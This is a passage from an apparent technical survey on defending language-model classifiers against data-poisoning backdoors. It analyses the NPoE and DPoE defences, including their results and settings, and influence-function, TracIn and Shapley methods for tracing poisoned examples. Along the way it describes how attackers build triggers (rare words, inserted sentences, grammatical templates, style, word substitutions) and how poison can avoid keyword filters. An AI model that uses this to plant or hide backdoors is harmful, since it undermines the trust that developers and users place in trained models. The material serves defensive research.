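The product protects the main model better here because undecided models affect it less, but it is more vulnerable to a small model that is confidently wrong. If the gate splits its weight equally between the model at 0.99 and another that gives the target label only 0.001, the error term is 0.76 for the product and 0.50 for the mixture. The main model would then learn the false label faster than with no defence.

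### Pre-training on the defender's own triggers

DPoE works only if its small model learns the trigger before the main model does, so NPoE trains its small models to detect triggers beforehand. The defender copies a small set of clean texts for each small model, plants one type of trigger in part of the copy, and trains the model to tell the altered texts from the clean ones. One model learns to detect rare words, and others learn to detect inserted sentences, the grammatical template or a writing style. The defender chooses the particular words, sentences and styles without knowing the attacker's.

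This stage does not involve the target label. The small models learn to connect triggers with that label in the second stage, when NPoE trains them together with the gate and the main model on the poisoned data. The loss is the same as in DPoE with R-Drop, and the defender again keeps only the main model.

Pre-training requires a small clean set, which Graf and colleagues suggest selecting by hand, and a guess at the types of trigger, neither of which DPoE needs. In their experiments the guess was always right, since the small models were pre-trained for every type the attacker used. For attacks without a stylistic trigger, no model was pre-trained for style and two were pre-trained for inserted sentences.

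Attackers can also use word substitutions as a trigger, for example by changing "when it hits its mark" to "when it touches its mark". *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests defences against this kind of trigger, but none of NPoE's small models is designed for it.

A defender who had examples of the attacker's trigger could probably learn to recognise it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compares how well attackers and defenders recognise grammatical, stylistic and statistical triggers after training on comparable labelled examples. With 10,000 trigger examples, the defender was nearly as accurate as the attacker for all three types. But an NPoE defender has labelled examples only of triggers they made themselves, and a model that has learned to recognise Shakespearean style may not recognise biblical style.

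### The detected poison rate

To choose settings, Graf and colleagues adapt the substitute validation set from DPoE. They flag a training example as poisoned if the trigger-only models together give its label a probability above a threshold B and the main model gives it one below a threshold R. They then add a second measure, the detected poison rate, which is the share of the training data that a setting flags:

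$$d = \frac{\left|\{i : p_{i,y_i} < R \ \text{and}\ \bar{b}_{i,y_i} > B\}\right|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

Here b̄ is the trigger-only models' joint prediction q converted back into probabilities, y<sub>i</sub> is the training label of example i, and |𝒟| is the number of training examples.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5% of 6,900 reviews with a rare word, 5% with a fixed sentence and 10% with the grammatical form. With one setting, the trigger-only models learn all three triggers, and d is near 20%. With another, they miss the grammatical form, and d is near 10%. In the second case, the flagged reviews contain only the word and sentence triggers, which the main model resists, so the defence looks perfect even though 690 grammatical examples have reached the main model. The defender can tell from the lower value of d that something may be wrong.

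The detected poison rate, d, may matter more than Graf and colleagues suggest. If a defender flags examples anew for each setting and R is low, the main model always scores perfectly on the flagged examples, as with DPoE. Only d then distinguishes a setting that caught three triggers from one that caught two.

The defender can use d only to compare settings, because the true poison rate is unknown. If every setting misses the stylistic trigger, no setting looks unusual. Clean examples that the main model gets wrong can also inflate d, so the setting with the highest d is not necessarily the best. Raising B excludes more of these difficult examples and lowering R excludes more easy ones, but both changes leave fewer examples to judge by.

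### Results on three tasks

Graf and colleagues tested NPoE with four trigger-only models and BERT as the main model. They used SST-2, OffensEval and TREC, which has about 5,500 training questions in six categories. The three-trigger attack poisoned 5% of the data with rare words, 5% with a fixed sentence and 10% with the grammatical form. The four-trigger attack poisoned a further 10% with a writing style, for a total of 30%.

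The NPoE paper compares the method with its own re-implementation of DPoE with R-Drop, and with six other defences. One of the six, CUBE, groups the training examples by the model's internal representations of them and removes groups that look poisoned. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task and trigger | No defence | Clean data | CUBE | DPoE | NPoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 99.8% | 8.3% | 15.4% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
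| SST-2, fixed sentence | 100% | 10.9% | 65.7% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| SST-2, grammatical | 95.6% | 27.2% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 40.0% |
| SST-2, style | 86.4% | 17.4% | 88.9% | 85.1% | 61.3% |
| SST-2, three triggers | 94.8% | 17.5% | 37.5% | 34.6% | 26.0% |
| SST-2, four triggers | 90.0% | 16.8% | 82.6% | 53.7% | 44.7% |
| OffensEval, rare word | 100% | 5.8% | 96.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| OffensEval, fixed sentence | 100% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 1.8% |
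| OffensEval, grammatical | 98.1% | 3.2% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| OffensEval, style | 84.1% | 0.8% | 16.3% | 82.7% | 0.6% |
| OffensEval, three triggers | 98.7% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| OffensEval, four triggers | 90.8% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 51.1% | 43.6% |
| TREC, rare word | 100% | 3.4% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| TREC, fixed sentence | 100% | 6.1% | 42.1% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| TREC, grammatical | 100% | 3.9% | 99.5% | 87.2% | 4.2% |
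| TREC, style | 59.6% | 2.0% | 61.6% | 58.1% | 28.8% |
| TREC, three triggers | 100% | 3.4% | 99.7% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| TREC, four triggers | 86.2% | 6.4% | 88.9% | 85.2% | 10.8% |

NPoE had a lower attack success rate than DPoE in all 18 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. It was much less effective than usual against the style trigger on SST-2, where 61.3% of attacks still succeeded, and against all four triggers together on SST-2 and OffensEval.

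On OffensEval, each trigger alone succeeded less than 2% of the time against NPoE, but the four together succeeded 43.6% of the time. The test inputs contain the triggers in the same proportions as the training data: a third have the grammatical form, a third have the style, and a third have either a rare word or the fixed sentence. If attacks had succeeded in only one of these thirds, the overall success rate could not have exceeded about 33%. More than one type of trigger must therefore have succeeded, which Graf and colleagues designed NPoE to prevent.

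We can also use the results to test the claim that a single small model cannot cope with a mixture of triggers. If mixing made no difference, DPoE's rate against a mixed attack would be the average of its rates against the separate triggers, weighted by each trigger's share of the mixture. The table compares this expected rate with the measured one.

| Task | Three triggers, expected | Three triggers, measured | Four triggers, expected | Four triggers, measured |
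|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 51% | 34.6% | 62% | 53.7% |
| OffensEval | 10% | 3.1% | 34% | 51.1% |
| TREC | 51% | 14.5% | 53% | 85.2% |

DPoE did better than expected against every three-trigger attack, although each trigger was at least as common when tested alone as in the mixture. Mixing hurt DPoE on OffensEval and TREC when the attack included a stylistic trigger. So the claim has some support for mixtures with a stylistic trigger, but none for those without one.

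Graf and colleagues probably copied their figures for the older defences ONION, BKI, STRIP and RAP on SST-2 and OffensEval from Liu and colleagues, since the two sets match to the last rounded digit. The results for CUBE seem to be new, and they are erratic. On OffensEval, CUBE let through 96.1% of rare-word attacks when the rare word was the only trigger. In the three-trigger attack it let through 5.9% of all attacks, so it can have let through at most about a quarter of the rare-word ones. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 was 36.7% under the style attack, worse than guessing between two labels, which suggests a failed run or a misprint. Another group has confirmed one of the CUBE results. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) reports that CUBE let through 12.0% of rare-word attacks on SST-2 at the same poison rate, close to the 15.4% here.

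NPoE had little effect on clean accuracy, which stayed between 91.5% and 93.0% on SST-2. Compared with clean training, it was up to 2.8 points lower on OffensEval and always slightly higher on TREC. Differences this small may be due to chance. Accuracy also varied among the clean-trained models, from 93.4% to 96.6% on TREC and from 80.2% to 85.0% on OffensEval, even though it should be the same within each task because for these models the attacks differ only in the triggers used for testing.

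### The effects of pre-training and R-Drop

Graf and colleagues repeated the experiments without pre-training the trigger-only models. The table gives attack success with and without it.

| Trigger | SST-2, with | SST-2, without | OffensEval, with | OffensEval, without | TREC, with | TREC, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 7.2% | 8.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 9.0% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 16.7% | 54.1% |
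| Grammatical | 40.0% | 12.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| Style | 61.3% | 81.1% | 0.6% | 48.5% | 28.8% | 57.9% |
| Three triggers | 26.0% | 19.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% | 76.8% |
| Four triggers | 44.7% | 69.0% | 43.6% | 34.9% | 10.8% | 70.2% |

Pre-training helped against the style trigger on all three tasks, as one would expect if small models have trouble learning a style by themselves. It also helped against every attack on TREC. But against the grammatical trigger, leaving out pre-training lowered attack success on SST-2 from 40.0% to 12.9%, while raising it on TREC from 4.2% to 99.8%.

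Graf and colleagues suggest that what a small model learns from the defender's trigger may transfer more easily to some of the attacker's triggers than to others. This could explain why pre-training sometimes helps little, but poor transfer alone would not explain why it made the result on SST-2 three times as bad. Pre-training would have to do harm, for example by leading the gate to rely on a model that had specialised in the wrong feature.

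The result could also be due to chance. Without the head start, a slight early lead for the small models or the main model could decide which of them learns the trigger, and the success rate might be near 10% in one run and near 100% in another. Graf and colleagues report only one figure for each combination, so the table can't show whether the result comes from pre-training or an unlucky start.

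R-Drop is easier to assess because clean accuracy was higher with it in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by 4 to 13 points on TREC. But in six of those, attack success was higher too. For the style trigger on SST-2, attack success was 61.3% with R-Drop and 40.4% without it. Graf and colleagues chose their settings to balance clean accuracy against attack success, so a method that does better on one measure may do worse on the other.

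### Cost and sensitivity to settings

Training takes about twice as long with NPoE as with no defence. On one graphics card, Graf and colleagues measured 14.28 training steps per second for BERT alone, 10.35 for DPoE and 7.27 for NPoE with four trigger-only models. These measurements are rough, since NPoE ran more slowly with two models (6.96 steps per second) and three (6.07) than with four. They also cover only the joint training, not the pre-training that the small models need, and each setting a defender tries requires another full run. The finished classifier takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

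Graf and colleagues call the number of settings NPoE's main limitation. In addition to DPoE's settings, a defender must choose the depth of the gate and the depths of several trigger-only models instead of one. In tests with mixed triggers on SST-2, changing β or the depth of the gate made little difference, while using more trigger-only models gave better protection. Doubling the poison rate of the three-trigger attack slightly lowered its success, perhaps because more examples make a trigger easier for the small models to learn.

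Deeper trigger-only models also reduced attack success slightly. This trend presumably stops at some depth, since Clark and colleagues found in their work on dataset bias that a weak model as large as the main one often did more harm than good. The sensitivity tests did not cover single grammatical triggers, for which the results vary most.

### Two sets of results for DPoE

On SST-2, NPoE's advantage over DPoE depends on which DPoE results are correct. The table shows the attack success rates for DPoE with R-Drop, both as Liu and colleagues published them and as Graf and colleagues measured them, alongside the rates for NPoE.

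| Trigger on SST-2 | DPoE, Liu and colleagues | DPoE, Graf and colleagues | NPoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 6.1% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 12.6% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Grammatical | 23.0% | 90.6% | 40.0% |
| Three triggers | 12.7% | 34.6% | 26.0% |

By the original figures, DPoE is better than NPoE against three of these four attacks, and it is simpler and uses no clean data. A shorter write-up of DPoE by Liu and colleagues, which covers only SST-2, reports a similar 21.7% for the grammatical trigger but 26.0% for the three triggers together, twice the later figure. The result for mixed attacks was therefore less stable even in the original work.

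Different test conditions are unlikely to explain the gap for the grammatical trigger, because the attack was about equally successful in both papers, both against undefended models and against models trained on clean data. A general programming error is also unlikely, since the two papers' results for rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers agree well. The second team also had experience with the method, because Qin Liu and Muhao Chen worked on both papers.

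The choice of settings is a more likely cause. A defence can score perfectly on the substitute validation set even if its main model has learned the backdoor, and such a model also does well on clean data. The re-implemented DPoE fits this description, with a clean accuracy under the grammatical attack of 91.2%, compared with 91.5% for the undefended model and 88.9% for DPoE in the original paper. A defender who judged settings by these two measures could easily have picked settings that failed. The detected poison rate might have revealed the failure, but Graf and colleagues do not report it for any setting.

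The gap could also come from chance in which model learns the trigger first. Against the re-implemented DPoE, the grammatical attack succeeded 7.9% of the time on OffensEval but about 90% of the time on SST-2 and TREC. DPoE did much better on TREC when the same trigger was part of the three-trigger attack. Half of the test inputs in that attack had the grammatical form, and only 14.5% of all attacks succeeded, so the grammatical ones can have succeeded at most 29% of the time. A single small model can therefore absorb this trigger on TREC, even from half as many examples, but it did not do so reliably.

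No independent group seems to have repeated either DPoE or NPoE. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* tests the same four types of trigger and reruns five older defences, but not these two. He and colleagues compare their defence with four others, also excluding both. *P2P* (2025) tests the newer models Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1 and still uses ONION and BKI for comparison, but neither product-of-experts method. Running DPoE and NPoE several times from different random starts, and reporting the results for every setting rather than just the chosen one, would show whether the methods are unreliable or the second team chose a bad setting for DPoE.

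## Estimating how much one training example changes a model

DPoE and NPoE are designed to protect the main model without identifying which examples are poisoned. A defender who knew which examples cause a behaviour could, for example, delete them, correct their labels or check everything else from the same supplier. Influence scores are meant to identify those examples. Unlike DPoE, they already work for models that generate text, although the defender still has to choose which behaviour to measure without knowing the trigger.

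The direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example already takes too many runs on SST-2. For a large language model, even one extra run is hard to justify. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of pretraining in the millions of dollars, and a repeated run would give the influence of only one example.

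### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a technique from statistics to avoid retraining. The method calculates how far the best parameters would move if an example's weight in the training loss changed very slightly.

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples. If one example z gets an additional weight ε, the best parameters become

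$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i;\theta) + \varepsilon L(z;\theta)$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z;\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z;\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

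H is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for each parameter. Each entry is a second derivative of the average loss, which measures how fast the slope for one parameter changes as another changes.

Let f(θ) be the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of "positive" for a negative review that contains "cf". By the chain rule, f changes at the rate ∇f multiplied by the change in the parameters. An example in the training set has a weight of 1/n, so the estimated difference from including it is

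$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

The last factor, the gradient of the example's loss, describes how the example pushes the parameters. It is large when the model fits the example badly, so outliers can have a large influence.

The inverse Hessian converts this push into the distance each weight moves. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples. The weight of a common word hardly moves, because moving it would raise the loss on many other reviews, whereas moving the weight of a rare word would affect only a few. If the curvature for "cf" is a hundredth of the curvature for "film", and the two weights do not interact, the same push moves the weight of "cf" a hundred times as far.

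The gradient of the behaviour, ∇f, shows which of these movements matter. The weight of "cf" affects only inputs that contain "cf", so a poisoned review can have a large influence on predictions for those inputs and almost none on predictions for ordinary ones.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks generally meet neither condition, which limits how far a defender can trust the scores.

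### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and estimates the mean of eleven numbers. Ten are 0, and the eleventh, added by an attacker, is 11. Minimizing the total loss, with L = ½(θ − z)² for each number z, gives the mean, θ = 1. Without the poisoned value, θ would be 0, so the true influence of that value on the estimate is 1.

To apply the formula, we take f to be θ itself, so ∇f = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every value, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss on the poisoned value is 1 − 11 = −10. The estimated influence is therefore

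$$-\frac{1}{11} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-10) = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

The estimate is too low because the formula uses only the slope at ε = 0, but the best parameter, (1 + 11ε)/(1 + ε), isn't linear in ε. Removing the value means setting ε = −1/11, which makes the best parameter 0. The formula ignores that removing a value also removes its share of the loss's curvature, which lets the parameter move further. For a mean of n values, the true influence is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so the error would be negligible with 6,900 values.

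Koh and Liang also derive the effect of altering an example instead of removing it, as a defender does when correcting a false label. The calculation uses the difference between the new gradient and the old one. If we replace 11 with 0, the gradient changes from −10 to 1, and the predicted change in the estimate is −11/11 = −1. This prediction is exact because the number of values stays the same, and so the curvature does too.

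### Making the Hessian affordable

The Hessian for BERT's 110 million parameters would have about 12 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. They approximate H⁻¹∇f iteratively, using only the product of the Hessian and a vector at each step, and then multiply this one result by the gradient of each training example. Grosse and colleagues note that the approximation often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must be repeated for every new behaviour.

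Researchers also modify the Hessian to suit neural networks. Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, λ is a small constant called damping, and I is the identity matrix. G treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters, which rules out negative curvature, and adding λI makes the matrix invertible. These changes slightly alter what the formula estimates, which is now the effect of training a little more on the example while penalties keep the model's parameters and predictions close to where they are.

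Their method for inverting this matrix is called EK-FAC, for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats each layer separately. If a layer has M inputs and P outputs, it has M × P weights, and its block of the curvature matrix has (MP)² entries. The gradient for one token is the product of the layer's inputs and the slopes at its outputs. EK-FAC starts by assuming that these two are statistically independent, so that the block splits into two much smaller matrices:

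$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

A is an M × M table of how the inputs vary together, and S is a P × P table of how the output slopes vary together. The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. Inverting A and S separately is enough to invert the product.

The independence assumption is crude, so EK-FAC corrects the result by keeping the main directions of variation found from A and S but remeasuring the size of the gradients along each direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, it stores 21 million numbers instead of 16 trillion. This is still more than five times the layer's 4 million weights. Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, but the defender does it once per model and can then use it for any behaviour.

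Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, use a different shortcut. They replace the Hessian of each layer with the average, over the training examples, of the gradient multiplied by itself. Inverting this average is hard, but inverting the term for a single example is easy, because it has a known formula. DataInf therefore inverts each example's term first and averages afterwards:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

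Here g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of example i in that layer. If a network has L layers of D parameters each, DataInf's computation grows with nDL and its memory with D. Exact inversion takes nD²L + D³L operations and D² memory. The bound on DataInf's error grows with D², so Kwon and colleagues recommend the method for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

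The average squared gradient, which replaces the Hessian, can misestimate curvature on poisoned data. It equals the curvature only if the training labels follow the model's own probabilities, and an attacker's labels may not. In the example of the mean, the squared gradients are 1 for each clean value and 100 for the poisoned one, so their average is 10, while the true curvature is 1. With the damping that Kwon and colleagues use, exact inversion gives an influence of 0.08, and DataInf's change of order happens to raise this to 0.41, but the true influence is 1. Grosse and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing labels from the model's predictions when they estimate curvature. The error should also be smaller in a model that has fully learned a backdoor, because such a model fits the poisoned examples well, which makes their gradients small.

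### The cost of the training gradients

Once the Hessian is manageable, computing a gradient for every training example takes the most compute. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. They tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the behaviour under study. This filter could fail badly against a careful attacker, since the poisoned examples in the James Bond experiments shared no word with the trigger phrase.

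They also studied many behaviours in one pass through the data. To fit hundreds of behaviours' gradients into memory, they stored a rank-32 approximation of each, which builds a large matrix from only 32 pairs of vectors. The compression changed the scores very little.

Other methods compress the training gradients so that a defender can save and reuse them. Multiplying a long vector by a suitable random matrix shortens it while roughly preserving its dot products with other vectors. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, which shortens a layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs separately, so it never builds the full gradient. If each is shortened to 64 numbers, a defender stores only 4,096 numbers per example for a layer with 4 million weights. A related method, LESS, computes gradients only for the small matrices that LoRA adds.

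In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) timed several methods on 10,000 conversations with a model of one billion parameters. Comparing gradients without a Hessian took 1,373 seconds, LESS took 4,801 and DataInf took 5,037. Their own method, which trains a small text encoder to reproduce gradient-based rankings from the text alone, took 126 seconds, plus 247 to set up. But its performance drops sharply on text unlike its training data, which is a serious drawback for a defender because an attacker's examples may be unlike that data.

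Influence can also be estimated in reverse, by training on the text whose loss defines the behaviour and measuring how the loss on each training example changes. This works because the influence formula gives the same value when the text and the training example are swapped. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make two copies of a model, train one to make a given output more likely and the other to make it less likely, and compare their losses on every training example. This requires no gradients for the training examples. However, they rank examples by the absolute difference in loss, which does not show whether an example makes the output more or less likely.

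### Following the course of training

The influence function looks only at the finished model. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, instead add up what an example did at each step of training. Their method is called TracIn. If a step uses only the example z, it changes the parameters by −η∇L(z; θ). For a small step, the loss on a test input z′ then falls by about

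$$\eta\,\nabla L(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta)$$

The product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, meaning that training on z also improves the prediction for z′. For a batch, TracIn divides each example's product by the batch size. Following every step would require replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

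$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z';\theta_i)$$

In a study of a backdoor, z′ would be a negative review that contains the trigger and has the target label "positive". Poisoned examples should then have high scores, because training on them lowers the loss on that false label.

TracIn needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum, but a defender has to keep checkpoints and compute each example's gradient at every one. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients late in training are tiny. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The original derivation also assumes one example per step and no momentum, assumptions that Hammoudeh and Lowd call unrealistic.

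A TracIn score does not predict what would happen without the example. Suppose we find the mean of the eleven numbers by gradient descent, starting from 0, with all the values in every batch and η = 0.1. After 100 steps the estimate is almost exactly 1. If we score each value by the total change its gradients make to θ, the poisoned value scores 9.2 and each clean value scores −0.82. The eleven scores add up to 1, the total change in θ. But the poisoned value's score keeps rising after the estimate has settled, because its gradient still raises θ at each step while the clean values' gradients lower it again. TracIn may still rank the poisoned value first, but 9.2 is far from its true influence of 1.

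Unrolling corrects this by tracking how later training alters the effect of each step. If example z is in the batch B at step s of a run with T steps, its estimated effect on the final behaviour is

$$-\frac{\eta_s}{|B|}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

H<sub>t</sub> is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and η = 0.1, each later step keeps 90% of the change, so 35% remains after ten steps. Adding up all 100 steps for the poisoned value gives 0.91, the same as the influence function, because training has converged. In a run that stops early, unrolling can also account for the changing step size and for when the example appeared, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains.

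Exact unrolling has to retrace the training run backwards, which requires the run's intermediate states. *MAGIC* (2025) does this without storing them all. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to balance computation against disk space for a run of N steps. The original technique uses computation proportional to N log N and disk space proportional to log N, while *Bergson*'s own uses less computation, proportional to N, but more disk space, proportional to √N.

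SOURCE, the less compute-intensive method from the 2024 paper on approximate unrolling, needs only a few checkpoints. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each.

Most of these formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example therefore changes those averages as well as the parameters. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that assuming plain gradient descent for models trained with AdamW was a major source of error, so they extended unrolling to track changes in both the averages and the parameters.

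### Data Shapley in one training run

The influence of an example depends on which other examples are in the training set. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every possible set. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) gives the standard definition, which we can write as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\big]$$

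D is the full training set, S is a subset without example i, and U is the performance of a model trained on a given set. Adding the examples one at a time in every possible order, and averaging the change in performance when example i is added, gives the same value. The exact calculation would take 2<sup>n</sup> training runs for n examples. The original Data Shapley method samples random orders and stops adding examples once they make a negligible difference, but it still trains many models.

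*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) assigns each example a Shapley value at every update, based on how the test loss would have changed if only some of the data had contributed. It sums each example's values over the run, and these sums add up to the total reduction in loss. If the step is small, the change in loss is nearly a sum of separate terms, one for each example, and an example's Shapley value is its own term. In that case the method amounts to TracIn calculated at every step.

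These scores are available during training, but *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the test data must be ready before training starts. A defender would therefore have to guess the trigger in advance. The checkpoint version of TracIn lets the defender wait until someone notices a suspicious output. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the defender stores | Main cost | Use during training |
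|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The training data | At least one run per example | No |
| EK-FAC | A trained model and its curvature factors | One gradient per example, after fitting the factors | Only with a model trained earlier |
| DataInf | A trained model and gradients for one layer at a time | Gradients for all examples, with no repeated approximation | Only with a model trained earlier |
| LoGra | A short vector per example and layer | One gradient per example, reusable for new behaviours | Only with a model trained earlier |
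| TracIn with checkpoints | A few checkpoints | One gradient per example and checkpoint | Yes, with the checkpoints so far |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and the curvature at each | Gradients and curvature for every segment | No |
| MAGIC | Selected states from the whole run | A backward pass through training | No |
| In-run Data Shapley | Running totals and test data chosen beforehand | Extra work at every step | Yes |

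Some methods in the table can still help before the main model's training begins. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to score the data for a larger one, then penalised the larger model for learning the tokens most responsible for toxic text. Deng and colleagues unroll training for only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can choose data as they go. Looking only a few steps ahead often worked as well as scoring over the full run, or better.

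### Why single scores can miss a group

Removing one of many near-identical examples, such as the 345 poisoned reviews in SST-2, may barely change the model. Garima and colleagues raise this as an objection to influence functions.

We can calculate the size of this problem for the toy classifier that adds up one weight per word. Suppose only w, the weight of "cf", can change, and the other words in every poisoned review contribute −3 to its score. The probability of "positive" is then 1/(1 + e<sup>3−w</sup>), which is 4.7% when w = 0. Training minimises the summed loss on 345 identical poisoned reviews plus a penalty of w²/2, which discourages large weights. The best weight is 6.89, which raises the probability of "positive" to 98.0%. The table shows how much of this increase different measures attribute to one review.

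| Measure | Change in the probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Adding one poisoned review when there are no others | 6.1 points |
| Shapley value of one of the 345 reviews | 0.27 points |
| Removing one of the 345 reviews | 0.005 points |
| Removing all 345 reviews | 93.3 points |

Multiplying the effect of removing one review by 345 gives 1.7 points, far below the true total of 93.3. Removing one review has little effect because the model already fits each poisoned review well, which makes that review's gradient small, and because the other 344 reviews keep the weight nearly unchanged. An accurate influence function would also give about 0.005 points, since it estimates the effect of removing one example, so the error comes from adding these estimates together.

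Shapley values avoid this because identical examples split their joint effect equally. TracIn also credits the copies for the early training steps, when the model had not yet learned the trigger and each copy made a difference. Neither method identifies on its own which examples belong together. With enough copies, each one's share can still be small.

The methods in Bergson assume that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. *MAGIC* predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly, but was less accurate when 20% was removed. A random 5% of the SST-2 training set would include about 17 of the 345 poisoned reviews, leaving 328 to maintain the backdoor. Removing all 345 poisoned reviews instead would also take out 5% of the data, but would eliminate the backdoor. A method could therefore do well on random removals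 and still greatly underestimate the effect of removing the poison.

Ordinary behaviour also depends on many training examples. Grosse and colleagues plotted the influence of training sequences on eight outputs of a model with 52 billion parameters. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a sequence multiplied the probability of the output by about 2.7. No sequence had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. The researchers concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many examples.

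### Scale and tools in 2026

Before Grosse and colleagues' work in 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to about 300 million parameters. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran influence functions with EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200 graphics cards. Their library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative. It stores a layer's inputs and output gradients instead of the full gradient whenever they take less memory, which does not change the scores. The speed tests covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, so they show that the method can handle a large model but leave its performance on a whole training set untested.

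Coalson and colleagues give a better idea of the computing time needed for large datasets. Scoring one billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters took 145 hours on an H100 graphics card. With a model of 160 million parameters and some other reductions in computation, it took 7.5 hours. At the same rates, a trillion tokens would take 145,000 hours with the larger model and 7,500 with the smaller one. A large developer could afford either, but the smaller model's scores are useful only if they carry over to the model that people will use.

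The dattri-LLM library can collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to its training loop. It can also score each batch against a chosen target and remove the lowest-scoring examples' contributions before the model updates. Liu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions, using conversation summaries as the target, and dropped the lowest-scoring half of each batch. This improved the model's predictions on the summaries. The test contained no deliberate poison, and scoring against clean text could miss a backdoor that hardly affects the model's predictions on such text.

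Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues, includes the first public versions of MAGIC and SOURCE. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. In one test, they used MAGIC to score individual tokens in a 130-million-token fine-tuning dataset for a 7-billion-parameter model. Unrolling requires checkpoints, but developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters, so outsiders can unroll their own fine-tuning of these models but not the original pretraining.

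Bergson also handles behaviours that are hard to express as a loss. The user has the model write several answers to a prompt, and another model grades how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. The grades determine the weight of each answer's gradient. A defender could look for the causes of a general tendency this way, such as giving harmful advice, without an example of the exact wording. For a backdoor, the prompts would still have to contain the trigger or something similar enough to activate it.

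## Finding poisoned examples by their influence, and how far the scores can be trusted

To trace a backdoor with influence scores, a defender would ideally start from the model's answer to an input that contains the trigger. But a defender who knew the trigger could usually search the training data for it, and would need influence scores only if the poisoned examples didn't contain the trigger, as in the earlier James Bond experiments.

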